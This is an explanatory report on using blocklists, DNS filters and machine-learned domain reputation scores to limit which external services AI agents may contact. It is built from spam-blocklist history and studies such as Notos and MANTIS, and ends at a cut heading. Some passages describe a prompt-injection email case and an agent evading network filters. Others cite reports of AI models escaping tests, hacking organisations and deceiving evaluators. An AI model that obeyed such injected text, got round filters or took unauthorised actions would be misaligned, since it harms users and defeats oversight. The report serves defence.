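# Can reputation scores for external services constrain autonomous AI agents?

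## How lists and scores decide what an agent may contact

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps and contacts outside services without a person approving each contact. An agent planning a trip might open a dozen websites, query an airline's programming interface and exchange messages with a hotel's own agent. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools, and notes that the system may run with little or no human oversight. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, therefore has to decide in advance which external services it may reach. An external service is anything outside the operator's own systems that the agent can contact,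 such as a website, a programming interface, a package registry (a public store of software components) or another agent.

One way to decide what an agent may contact is by reputation, allowing services with a good record and blocking those with a bad one. Mail servers, browsers and company networks have done this for over two decades to guard against spam, malicious sites and false identities. Governments now recommend related measures for agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries urge organisations to anticipate what could go wrong before they adopt agents. The trade outlet TechInformed reported that the agencies recommend trusted registries for third-party components and lists of approved tools. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*,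 Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. How much reputation systems need adapting depends on what each list or score measures, which varies from one stage of a request to the next.

### The path of a request

Suppose an agent requests the page at example.com/index.html. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) divides the systems involved into three parts: the endpoints (here the agent's machine and the web server), the network between them, and a "rendezvous" service that one endpoint uses to find the other. On the web, this service is the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a domain, a registered name such as example.com, into a numerical IP address. An operator can stop the request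 at any of these parts, but has different information about it at each.

Before an agent connects to example.com, its software asks a DNS server for the address. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026) recommends filtering at this point because no connection can start until the server answers. The server holds a list of bad names, which it can update automatically from a security organisation's feed, and it generally replies that a listed name does not exist. An operator who filters here can judge only the name, because the lookup does not reveal which page the agent wants or what it will send. Blocking a name also cuts off everything under it, including mail and web pages unrelated to the reason for the block.

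Next, the DNS server returns an IP address, and the agent's machine connects to it. A firewall can check the address against its own list, but blocking by address works poorly. Unrelated sites may share an address, so blocking one site can block others too. Barnes and colleagues also point out that the owner of a blocked site can move it to a new address by setting up the server there and changing a single DNS record.

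On an encrypted connection, the server then presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software trust to confirm who controls a domain. If the certificate is missing or invalid, the agent's software can refuse to continue. A valid certificate identifies the party at the other end but doesn't show whether that party is honest. In *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting*, Borenstein and Kucherawy (2013) draw this distinction for email, between authenticating an identity and assessing it. They observe that bad actors adopt authentication even faster than good ones, hoping that receivers will confuse authentication with assessment.

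The agent then requests the full web address, or URL, which includes the path to the particular page. The encryption that protects the connection hides this path from any filter in the network, leaving only outward signs such as the IP address, the port number, and the size and timing of packets. Judging the whole URL requires either decrypting the traffic at a proxy that the agent's machine has been set up to trust, or checking the URL inside the agent's software before encryption. The agent's operator can usually do both because it controls the machine, while an internet provider can seldom do either without its customers' cooperation.

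A URL can carry data to the site it points to. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. If someone tricks an agent into requesting a URL that contains a user's email address, the request itself leaks the address, whatever page comes back. The same post describes a gap in lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can begin on a trusted domain and forward the agent somewhere else, and a check of only the first domain misses the real destination.

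The content that the agent reads comes last. The agent can learn little about it from a good name, a clean address and a valid certificate, because site owners often don't write what appears on their sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, notes that hostile instructions can appear in user reviews or in third-party material embedded in a page.

In Parker's account, Google's browser agent combines four checks on the sites it contacts. For each task, a component that never reads untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. The agent can visit only those sites, and it can click and type on only some of them (the first version tracked only the sites where it could click and type). Another check limits URLs generated by the model to known public ones. The agent also asks the user to confirm before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as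 banks, and Google's Safe Browsing service scans for known scams. Only the Safe Browsing check concerns a site's bad conduct. Banks are listed as sensitive because of the damage an agent could do there, and a reputable site can still be irrelevant to the task.

### Lists, scores and newcomers

With a blocklist, an agent may contact any service except those listed. With an allowlist, which security engineers also call default-deny, it may contact only the services listed. Barnes and colleagues observe that the purpose often determines the choice. Allowlists suit cases where the permitted traffic is narrow, such as a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted software), and blocklists suit cases where someone wants to remove a few items from an otherwise open internet. An agent that only installs software from a single registry needs very little of the internet, while one that researches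 open-ended questions may need pages that nobody could have listed beforehand.

A reputation score is a rating, computed from a service's past conduct or associations, that an operator uses to predict how the service will behave. In the scheme that Borenstein and Kucherawy describe, a client asks a provider about an identifier, such as a domain. The provider returns an assertion and a number, typically between 0.0 and 1.0, that indicates how strongly the provider agrees with the assertion. The client must then turn that number into a decision, for instance by refusing every sender that scores above 0.8 on "sends spam".

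The three methods differ most in how they treat a service that nobody has seen before. A blocklist admits it, an allowlist rejects it, and a score can do either, depending on whether it rates bad behavior or good behavior. The IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards, defines a rating of 0.0 for email senders as meaning that no data support the accusation. A domain registered this morning and a company with a clean ten-year record can therefore both score zero for spam, and an operator that blocks senders at 0.8 admits both. If the score instead rates how reliable senders are, the new domain still gets zero but fails any threshold above zero. *Considerations Regarding Third-Party Reputation Services* (Kucherawy, 2013), a draft that never became a standard, suggests as a partial remedy that providers be able to report how many data points a rating is based on and how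 old they are, so that clients can tell a sender with no history from one with a good history.

Both lists and scores can also be wrong about services with a long history. A false positive is a legitimate service wrongly rated or listed as bad. Allowlists also block many harmless services that no one has judged, and these are harder to count than false positives.

Newcomers matter so much because every record of past conduct is tied to an identifier, and new identifiers are easy to get on the internet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model strangers who meet in pairs. Each gains 1 if both cooperate, while a player who cheats a cooperating partner gains 2 at the partner's expense. If names are permanent, other players can punish the cheat at the next meeting. If players can change names freely, the cheat keeps the 2 and returns as a newcomer with no record.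 The remaining defence is to treat all newcomers badly until they have earned better, which also penalises honest ones. Kucherawy reaches a similar view from experience with email, where the owner of a bad reputation can shed it by moving to a new address or registering a new domain, whereas few senders earn and keep a good one. He therefore favours systems that identify good actors. Under such a system, an adversary gains little from a new name and has more reason to target names that are already trusted.

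### Three threats

Operators use these controls against three different dangers, and a list that works against one may do nothing about another.

In the oldest case, a hostile service does the harm itself, as when a site distributes malware or imitates a bank to collect passwords. Victims can report the service, and their reports can warn later visitors. Reputation systems developed around this case and fit it best.

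In a prompt injection attack, an outsider tries to make an agent follow their instructions by placing text in material the agent will read. The text may be on a respectable website or in an ordinary email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and told the reader's AI assistant that it had authority to submit an employee's details to an external system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI reports that filters designed to separate malicious text from ordinary text do not usually catch such attacks, because detecting them is like detecting a lie and the filters often lack the context to do so.

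According to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs a source, meaning some way to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Operators can use a list to restrict where an agent reads from or where it sends data. Restricting what it reads is a weak defense wherever strangers can post on a trusted site. Restricting where it sends data looks more promising, since this can work even after the attacker has fooled the agent, provided that no permitted destination will pass the data on.

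In the third case, the agent itself acts against its operator's wishes. NIST's call for evidence treats this as a separate category of risk, in which a model that nobody has tampered with still pursues the wrong objectives. NIST also lists models with deliberately planted backdoors, but the two look much alike to an operator who controls only the network, because in both cases the operator must contain the agent's own behaviour. There are already reports of such behaviour. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure about its own models and mentions that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reports that a UK evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

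Reputation scores are poorly suited to this third threat, in which the agent endangers the service, because they estimate the danger a service poses to its visitors. If anything, an excellent reputation makes an organisation easier for the agent to reach. The agent may also try to evade the filter. Barnes and colleagues argue that blocking inside the network leads to an arms race whenever the endpoints have a reason to evade it, because nearly any permitted channel can carry other traffic. They had human users in mind, most of whom will not go to much trouble to get around a block, but an operator cannot count on a capable agent to be similarly reluctant.

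### Four questions to ask of any reputation

Kucherawy lists thirteen things a client should find out about a reputation provider before relying on it, including its basis for listing and how it handles disputes. Barnes and colleagues judge blocking systems by their scope, their precision, how easily a target can escape them and how they affect existing security. Four questions cover most of these points and apply equally to a spam blocklist and a registry of AI agents.

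A reputation score may apply to a name, an address, an owner or one exact URL, and it reflects only some kinds of conduct. For example, a domain's clean spam record doesn't show whether strangers can plant instructions in its comment pages.

A list or score reflects bad conduct only after someone notices the harm and reports it, and the provider publishes the change. Rose and colleagues write that DNS filtering can counter a threat across a whole network within minutes, but only once the provider knows about the threat. Removal can also lag. If attackers take over a legitimate machine and a provider lists it, outsiders may be unable to tell when the owner has repaired it.

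A good reputation might require a registration fee, or it might take years of good behaviour. Kucherawy expects some actors to study which behaviour earns a favourable rating and imitate it. False data can also distort a rating. Providers who draw on many independent sources are harder to fool, but building that range of sources takes money and time.

If a rating is too favourable, the operator lets in malware or leaks data, and an outside organisation may suffer from what the agent does next. If it is too harsh, a legitimate service loses visitors, and in Kucherawy's experience there is often no visible procedure for correcting the mistake. He also describes rating providers that shut down their services and gave every subject the worst possible rating to make clients stop sending queries, which led clients who trusted the ratings to reject all their incoming traffic.

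## Spam blocklists

The oldest reputation lists on the internet rate senders of email. *Block and Roll* (Lloyd, Hernandez-Gañán and Tajalizadehkhoob, 2023) traces them to a list of spam-sending IP addresses that the engineer Paul Vixie created in the 1990s. In 1997 his colleague Eric Ziegast built the first DNSBL (DNS-based blocklist), which mail servers consult through a DNS query. It worked well against spammers who stayed at one address. Spammers then began relaying their messages through other people's poorly secured mail servers, and volunteers and companies built more lists to catch those servers, according to *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012). By 2012 there were more than 700 public DNSBLs.

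### From spamtrap to bounce message

*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 DNSBL providers, which compile the blocklists, and found that their most important source of evidence of abuse is the spamtrap, an email address that looks normal but has no user. Some spamtraps never had a user, and others belonged to people who gave them up. The provider keeps its traps secret and leaves them where spammers harvest addresses but ordinary correspondents do not look. Nobody has a good reason to write to such an address, so the provider treats any machine that does as a likely spammer. Some providers also watch the mail they relay for customers, or collect logs from partner organisations.

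The provider then applies its listing rules. Spamhaus, the most widely used provider, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whether or not the content is legal or objectionable. Its investigators maintain a main list of 30,000 to 40,000 entries, which also covers machines that host malware or serve spammers in other ways. Other lists do not require misconduct. For example, one Spamhaus list contains address ranges that should never send mail directly, according to the internet providers that own them, and another contains every newly registered domain for 24 hours.

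Some providers also list a whole range of addresses because a few in it sent spam, even without evidence against the rest. Lewis and Sergeant accept this as long as the provider discloses it, so that administrators know what they are adopting. They apply the same standard to "spite listings", in which a provider lists people who have insulted it.

When a machine connects to a mail server to deliver a message, the server reverses the four numbers in the machine's IP address, adds the name of the list and looks up the result in DNS. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) gives the example of 192.0.2.99, which becomes 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If the machine is on the list, DNS usually returns 127.0.0.2, which is a code rather than a real destination. Otherwise, it reports that no such name exists. The list's provider can attach a short text explaining the entry.

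All this can happen before the server has received any of the message. The server may treat the listing as one factor in a spam score, or it may refuse the mail outright. If it refuses, the sender gets a bounce message, which often names the list and repeats the provider's explanation. The US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) preferred DNSBLs to content filters for this reason. Its *Quantitative Evaluation of DNSBLs* (2005) argues that a sender whose mail bounces at least knows about it, while a message in a spam folder goes unanswered.

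Most providers delete entries automatically after a set time, and many let the owner of an address ask for earlier removal. Lewis and Sergeant say a provider should answer these requests within two days and must answer within seven. If a list detects spam quickly, they favour removing addresses with no questions asked, since a real spammer will soon be listed again. They oppose removal fees, which they consider close to extortion.

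Blocklist providers follow this advice unevenly. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* states that removal is always free, but only the internet provider responsible for an address can request its removal from the main list, so a small company must first persuade its internet provider that the problem is solved. Li and colleagues found three other blocklist providers that charge for early removal, in one case up to $500. A fourth refuses to remove an address until it is off 14 other lists. A fifth accepts requests only from the listed address, which shuts out customers who share a hosted mail server.

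Providers also struggle to pick out the occasional listing that is a real error. Levine (2025) wrote to a mailing list for network operators that "Everyone who's listed insists that it's a mistake", but some of them are confused and many lie.

### One provider behind most of the blocking

Li and colleagues searched 190 million bounce messages for the names of DNSBL providers to find out how many mail servers use these lists. Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received the messages over the 15 months up to September 2023. Bounce messages from 307,244 domains included the name of a DNSBL. About 90% of these domains relied on Spamhaus, and about 95% used only one DNSBL. The true number of users is higher, because some bounce messages don't identify the list used, and the sample covers only domains that Coremail's customers wrote to.

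Big mail services rely on Spamhaus as well. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a DNSBL, and all of those used Spamhaus. When the researchers sent mail from an address on Spamhaus's list to 15 popular services, seven, including Outlook, Yahoo and iCloud, rejected more than 99% of it. Outlook also hosts the mail of about 60% of the 307,244 domains, so the owners of many of those domains may never have chosen a blocklist themselves.

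A mistake at Spamhaus would therefore reach most of these domains at once, and few of them have a second list to compare it with. Such a mistake has already happened at a smaller provider, Cisco's SpamCop, which was a distant second in the count with about 5% of the domains. On 31 January 2021 its domain registration expired. According to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*, the name then pointed to a domain parking service, which puts placeholder pages on unused domains. Every lookup now returned an address, and many mail servers read any address as "listed". HetrixTools (2021), which monitors blocklists for its customers, saw SpamCop's list mark every IP address as bad.

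Thousands of organisations found their mail blocked. Some of the receiving servers' administrators may not have known that they depended on SpamCop. In Sophos' security software, for example, one group of blocklists included SpamCop by default, and the company told customers to remove it from their settings (*SpamCop RBL blocking emails*, 2021). SpamCop renewed the domain, and the list was working again the next day.

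Lewis and Sergeant had warned of this nine years earlier. They also mention the opposite failure, in which a provider deleted all its entries. That is harder to notice because nobody receives a bounce. They recommend that administrators regularly test each list with two reserved addresses, one that should always be listed and one that never should be.

They also hold that the administrator who adopts a list is responsible for what it blocks, since the provider only publishes an opinion. Li and colleagues found that some providers take the same view and so have little incentive to protect their lists against manipulation. Most mail services can't build their own list. Domain registries have also started to act on these lists. Four registries, which together run 51 top-level domains, delete many of the new domains that appear on a DNSBL, and one registry does so within about a day. A listing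 meant to help mail servers filter email can therefore take an entire website offline.

### How accurate the lists are

Nobody has a complete record of who sends spam, so nobody can count all of a list's errors. Lloyd and colleagues, who work for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, propose partial measures. An outsider can directly measure how many entries a list has, how many also appear on other lists, how early they appear and how quickly they turn over. Sampling gives a rough idea of how many entries are still active, how many are false positives and how accurate the threat labels are. The outsider depends on what the provider discloses for the rest, such as which regions the provider can't see into or how often it retests entries.

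False positives are the hardest of these to estimate. Lloyd and colleagues know of no list of certifiably good domains, so they check how many of a blocklist's entries are among the web's most popular domains, which are less likely to be malicious. NBER used a similar substitute in 2005. It ran 86,252 messages to its staff through 16 lists, then checked how many of its known correspondents' mail servers were on each. It did this for two groups of correspondents: 1,473 people it had invited to conferences and about 39,000 people who had registered on its website. The table gives the results for six of the lists.

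| List | Incoming mail blocked | Conference guests' servers listed | Registered users' servers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1.dnsbl.net.au | 65.5% | 0.53% | 4.77% |
| blackholes.five-ten-sg.com | 50.2% | 1.32% | 8.59% |
| Spamhaus SBL-XBL | 49.2% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Spamhaus XBL | 44.7% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| SpamCop | 35.6% | 0.00% | 0.86% |
| SPEWS level 1 | 7.9% | 0.55% | 2.54% |

The strictest list blocked the most mail, but strictness alone doesn't explain the differences between lists. SPEWS blocked very little mail and still listed more of the conference guests' servers than Spamhaus did. NBER's practical choice was between Spamhaus's XBL, a list of compromised machines, and the list at the top of the table. NBER decided against switching to the top list, which would have stopped 18,000 more messages in a week but also refused 1,862 more registered users' servers. The counts probably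 miss some errors, because many organisations send mail from different servers than they receive it on.

The same memo gives a reason to distrust published error rates. People whose mail gets through write again, and each message counts as a success, while those whose mail bounces tend to give up after one attempt. The error rate per message is therefore much lower than the share of people who can't get through.

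Spamhaus's archived page *Blocklist Removal Center* describes the false positive rate of its combined list as too low to measure. Gallagher (2025), in *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, reports a more recent claim of 0.02% and notes that outsiders can hardly verify it. But the independent evidence is favourable. Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, found that Spamhaus data combined with a free spam filter caught 99.3% of spam and blocked no legitimate mail apart from some newsletters. Results depend on the product, however. Miller (2022), in *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?*, reports that two services with the Spamhaus name scored 99.54% and 72.22% in the same test.

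Blocklists that catch more spam usually also block more legitimate mail. In 2010 a contributor to a network operators' mailing list reported that Barracuda, a rival list, had blocked 87% of mail over six months, compared with 82% for Spamhaus. Barracuda also had more false positives, at 1.6 per 10,000 messages compared with 0.3 for Spamhaus. Souvestre, in *Spamhaus and Barracuda Networks BRBL*, had seen similar numbers and added that the two lists caught somewhat different spam, so using both worked better than using either alone.

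Large mail services are often listed. Li and colleagues checked 50,987 outgoing mail servers of popular domains every 12 hours for two months. About 77% appeared on at least one DNSBL, and 17% appeared on Spamhaus's. The listed servers included some from Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo. These listings may be correct, since spammers also open accounts at large services, but they harm everyone else who sends mail through the same server.

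The lists also differ greatly in coverage. Among those Lloyd and colleagues examined, most pairs shared less than about 5% of their entries. A few overlapped far more because one provider had copied from another. SURBL, for example, contained 85% of the domains on OpenPhish, a list of phishing sites. An administrator who sees a domain on both lists might mistake one finding for two independent ones.

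Lists also differ in speed. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measures how long other lists took to add phishing domains that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had already detected. The median delay was 2.3 days for the fastest list and about 930 days for the slowest. Even the fast lists had average delays of over 140 days, because they added some domains very late. These lists cover websites rather than mail senders. Spamhaus's mail data is updated much faster. Spamhaus Technology's *Busting Blocklist Myths* (2021) puts the time from detection to listing at under 20 seconds, not counting how long the sender was active before detection.

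### Ruining a good name

Li and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could cause a listing on purpose. They set up their own mail servers, which sent nothing harmful, and tried to get them listed by the 29 providers. They succeeded with 14, including Spamhaus and SpamCop. The fastest listing took three minutes, and all took no more than 24 hours. The servers generally stayed listed for seven to 30 days until the providers removed them automatically. The exception was SpamCop, which repeatedly listed and delisted them over about three days.

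The researchers did not try this on anyone else's servers, but infer the danger to a large mail service from the two months of monitoring described above. Providers can keep a list of important servers that they will never block, but about 77% of the popular servers had been on a blocklist, so they were evidently not protected in this way. A large service can also spread its mail over other servers while some are blocked, which a small company with one server can't do.

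The team reported the weakness to all 14 providers, and five had confirmed it by publication. Spfbl promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike said that defences would be difficult to afford. Gbudb and SURBL acknowledged the potential harm but said that it did not affect them much. The other nine, including Spamhaus, had not replied.

Friedman and Resnick saw easily replaced identities as a problem because a cheat could discard a bad name. The experiment points to a different problem, which is that an attacker can give somebody else a bad name. On half of these lists, this took a few hours' work. The attack burdens the victim more than the attacker, since a listing that took minutes to cause can last a week or longer. Li and colleagues recommend that providers gather evidence from several sources before listing anyone, and that mail services consult more than one list. Consulting more lists helps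 only if they are independent, and the ICANN researchers found that some copy from each other.

### The case for the lists

Despite all this, mail administrators have good reasons to keep using DNSBLs. A lookup uses almost no resources. According to Spamhaus Technology, a server can stop 95% or more of spam before it accepts a message for closer inspection, which saves bandwidth, storage and computing power. Content filters, which use more resources, then have to check only the remainder.

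Spamhaus Technology also argues that blocklists can act before harm happens. When criminals hijack a range of addresses, abuse nearly always follows, so Spamhaus lists the range immediately. It also examines domains as people register them and lists suspicious ones before they send anything. When it does have to react, it can still protect most of the targets by acting quickly. For a spam campaign that lasts five minutes, the company estimates that 90% of those affected will have protection.

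False positives can also put pressure on internet providers to stop spam. NBER points out that a provider has little reason to stop its customers from sending spam until other people begin to refuse its legitimate mail. By this argument, strict lists do a public service, although NBER itself chose a milder one. Spamhaus uses this pressure deliberately. If a network ignores its notices for long enough, Spamhaus may list the network's own infrastructure or even all its addresses, including those of customers who did nothing wrong. Spamhaus (2024) tells network operators that it does this very rarely, as a last resort when a network doesn't respond, refuses to act or lies about having solved the problem.

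The pressure works because people harmed by a listing can complain to someone who can fix the cause. A business whose mail bounces will call its internet provider, which can disconnect the spammer and ask for the listing to be removed.

### From incoming mail to outgoing requests

In email, the receiver checks the sender's reputation against a blocklist to protect itself. An AI agent that requests a web page is in the sender's position, so a DNSBL used the same way would help websites turn away badly behaved agents. Tools for this already exist. Spamhaus mentions a web server add-on that refuses form submissions and similar requests from addresses on its main list. Such a list could even put pressure on operators, whose addresses would be blocked if their agents misbehaved. But the websites would be constraining the agents, and only after an agent had caused trouble somewhere.

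An operator that wants to limit its own agent has to rate destinations instead of senders. Some organisations do this for human users with DNS filters, and Plonka, Palacio and Perouli (2025), in *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?*, measured what such filters would block. They compared a week of real DNS traffic from a network that serves hundreds of research and educational institutions, containing 1.79 million different names, with three free threat lists. The largest list matched 2,907 of the names, the second 236 and the third 27. No name was on all three. One curator blocked a frequently requested domain that another made sure to keep reachable, and it was rarely possible to find out why a domain was on a list. Two operators with the same intentions could therefore give their agents quite different limits by choosing different lists.

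Websites are harder to rate than spammers, partly because they produce less evidence. A spammer has to write to huge numbers of strangers and eventually reaches a spam trap. A hostile page doesn't have to contact anyone, and if its text is aimed at one company's agent, there may be no other victims to report it. Hacked legitimate sites are even harder to handle. Spamhaus puts them in a separate category of its domain list and lets each customer decide whether to block them, warning that doing so may cause more false positives.

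Corrections would also be slower than in email. When a mail server refuses a message, the sender gets a bounce message and can appeal. When a filter stops an agent's request, nothing reaches the website, so its owner gets no such notice. Plonka and colleagues cite ICANN's recommendation that DNS filters return an error code showing that they have blocked a name, but only the requesting side would see that code. Even in email, knowing about a problem is often not enough. Gallagher describes a newsletter whose open rate fell from around 80% to 10% after its messages began landing in spam folders. Its owner appealed to Google but never got a clear answer or learned the cause, and the problem went away by itself after some months. A large company's own filters were probably to blame rather than a DNSBL, but the owner at least had subscribers who were missing their newsletter.

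An agent's operator may not notice when a filter wrongly blocks a service. An agent that can't reach one hotel's booking site may book a room at another, whereas someone expecting an email from a particular person can't replace it with an email from somebody else. The trip goes ahead, the first hotel loses a customer it never knew about, and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. NBER received almost no complaints about wrongly rejected mail and concluded that it needed another way to count errors. An operator would need one even more, such as having a person regularly check a sample of blocked requests.

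## Machine-learned domain reputation scores

A domain usually goes on a blocklist only after someone detects abuse on it. Attackers exploit the delay by using each domain briefly and then replacing it. Since about 2010, researchers have tried to counter this by training models to score domains before any abuse is detected, based on how closely they resemble known good and bad ones. An operator could use these scores for the many unfamiliar sites an agent encounters that aren't on any list.

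### Disposable domains

The oldest way around a blocklist is to abandon a domain once it is listed and register another. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014), in *Command & Control Understanding, Denying and Detecting*, describe this as crude but effective. They cite research at Google which found that domains hosting exploit kits, ready-made tools for attacking a visitor's browser, had a median lifetime of 2.5 hours. If victims arrive at a steady rate over those 2.5 hours, a list that blocks the domain after 30 minutes protects 80% of them, and one that takes three hours protects none.

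Attackers still often use newly registered domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks domains with dozens of security scanners. It estimates that attackers registered 89.3% of them. The rest were older or more popular sites that attackers had probably broken into. Half of the attacker-registered domains were at most 60 days old when first detected, and 30% were at most a week old. These ages include any time a domain sat unused, so attackers may have used it for much less time.

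Many attackers also register spare domains so they can continue after losing one. Estimates of how common this is depend on the definition. Mashood and Nabeel count a batch whenever attackers bought at least five domains from the same registrar (a company that sells domains) on the same day, and 77.9% of the attackers' domains belong to such a batch. Some of these batches must be coincidences, since the four busiest registrars each sold more than 90,000 of the domains. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* also requires the names to be similar and finds that only 7.9% of phishing domains qualify, but this rule misses spares with unrelated names. Coincidence can hardly explain the largest batch, in which one registrar sold 2,168 malicious domains in a day.

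To replace a domain, an attacker must pay a registration fee and do a little work. Raising the fee for one domain ending may only push attackers to others. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of how attackers choose where to register, describes how spammers switched to other endings when the registry for China's .cn domains tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about $0.15 to $10.

The defender has to find and list each new domain individually. Some providers respond by blocking every domain during its first day, which also blocks legitimate new ones.

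### How Notos scores an unknown domain

Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2010) observed in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* that domain names cost much less than IP addresses, so attackers tended to put new names on old addresses. A domain with no record of its own may therefore share an address with domains that have long records. The team used this pattern to build Notos, which it believed to be the first comprehensive system for scoring domains.

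Notos relies on passive DNS data, a running log of which domains pointed to which addresses. The data came from the DNS servers of an internet provider with 1.4 million users and from a data-sharing project. Notos computes 41 numerical features for each domain, in three groups.

Eighteen features describe the hosting, such as how many addresses the domain has used and how many networks and countries they are in. A legitimate company's addresses usually belong to a few organisations, while those behind a criminal domain are often scattered and may change constantly. Another 17 describe the names of other domains in the same networks. A company's domains often share a word, such as "google", whereas the domains in a spam campaign often look random. The last six count direct links to malicious activity, such as how many malware samples have contacted the domain and how many of its addresses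 are on blocklists.

One group of features can distinguish domains that another cannot. In one case, a set of malware domains had nearly the same hosting profile as Akamai, a company that keeps copies of popular websites on servers around the world. Notos could still separate the two because only Akamai's domain names followed a regular pattern.

Notos also needs labelled examples of good and bad domains. The team took bad domains from public blocklists, spamtraps and malware that it ran in a closed environment, and good domains from the web's most popular sites. It then used these examples to train a classifier, a program that turns a domain's features into a score. A score near 0 means that the domain is probably malicious, and a score near 1 means that it is probably legitimate. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks every domain that scores below it.

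Later systems follow much the same plan. *A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (Zhauniarovich, Khalil and colleagues, 2018) describes the general process as collecting DNS data, enriching it from other sources, training an algorithm on labelled domains and evaluating the result. Common additions include popularity rankings and registration records, which show how old a domain is and how many years its owner has paid for.

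With the threshold at 0.5, Notos caught 96.8% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.38% of good ones. But the good ones were the 500 most popular sites on the web, which are easy to recognise. When the team used the 100,000 most popular sites instead, Notos caught only 80.6% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.6% of good ones. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that many of the added sites were less professionally run or had a doubtful reputation. About 5% had been on a blocklist at some point. Sites that an agent has never seen before are likely to be even more obscure.

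Notos was often faster than the blocklists of its time. On 1 August 2009 the team scored 250,000 pairs of domains and addresses from that day's traffic, and 10,294 domains fell below the threshold. Within 60 days, 77.6% of them had appeared on at least one public blocklist, in some cases weeks after Notos flagged them. The team couldn't determine whether the rest were malicious. A threshold of 0.15 would have excluded all of them and kept all but four of the confirmed domains.

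Antonakakis and colleagues acknowledge that Notos can't reliably score a new domain on new addresses, because it has no history for them. It can also give a legitimate site a poor score if the site's hosting network contains many malicious domains, as happened with goldsgym.com. The team therefore did not intend Notos to be used alone. A spam filter, for instance, could count a low score against a message but still accept it if everything else looked harmless.

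### MANTIS and the neighbours of bad domains

*MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on neighbours. In its sample of ordinary DNS data, 0.2% of domains were malicious, compared with 6.3% of domains close to addresses that had hosted malicious ones. Attackers also reuse addresses. More than 80% of the addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also done so in the previous week.

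Their system, MANTIS, therefore begins each day with about 3,000 newly detected domains that attackers appear to have registered themselves. It looks up the addresses of these domains, then other domains that recently used the same addresses, and then the addresses of those. This produces a graph of roughly half a million connected domains, addresses and networks. A graph neural network, a machine-learning model for such data, combines each domain's features with those of its neighbours and estimates whether the domain is malicious.

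The connections alone aren't enough, because good and bad domains often share a host. Models that used only the connections wrongly flagged 13% to 21% of good domains. The chosen model, which also used features of the names and the hosting, wrongly flagged only 1.2%. MANTIS was also trained on a broader set of good domains than Notos was. About 46% of MANTIS's good domains came from outside the popularity rankings, including many new or little-visited sites.

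An operator can adjust the detection threshold. On average, MANTIS detects 95.6% of malicious domains at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 86.9% at a rate of 0.1%. The team uses the 0.1% setting for a daily blocklist, which gains about 19,000 new domains a day. A second version of MANTIS scores any domain on request, which is closer to what an agent would need. In a test on data from October 2022, this version detected 94.3% of malicious domains at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

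To check the MANTIS blocklist, Deniz and colleagues followed 1,000 of its domains for 60 days. At least one VirusTotal scanner eventually flagged 82.3% of them. An expert examined the doubtful domains that still had a working site and found 12 to be legitimate, so the team concludes that MANTIS was right 98.8% of the time. That figure may be too high, because many of the domains that no scanner flagged had no working site to examine. The team did not count these as errors, although it concedes that a missing site is only grounds for suspicion.

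At least five of the 12 domains that MANTIS is known to have wrongly flagged were less than three weeks old at the time, including novanclinic.com and biopell-medical.com. An agent looking for a local clinic or a new supplier could easily need such a site.

MANTIS detects newly registered malicious domains an average of three days and 17 hours after they first appear in DNS, compared with more than eight days for VirusTotal. Even three days is too late for many disposable domains. Deniz and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 60% of malicious domains were active for only a day.

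MANTIS is also limited to domains that attackers register themselves. It can't reliably detect a legitimate site that attackers have broken into, or a malicious page on a free web hosting service, because the neighbours in both cases are mostly harmless. Compromised sites made up about 18% of the malicious domains on the daily blocklists that the team analysed. In a test that included both kinds of site, the share of malicious domains it caught fell to 89.8% and its false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 4.55%. A scorer would likewise have no basis for flagging a respectable site where someone has planted a prompt injection.

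### Which signals attackers can fake

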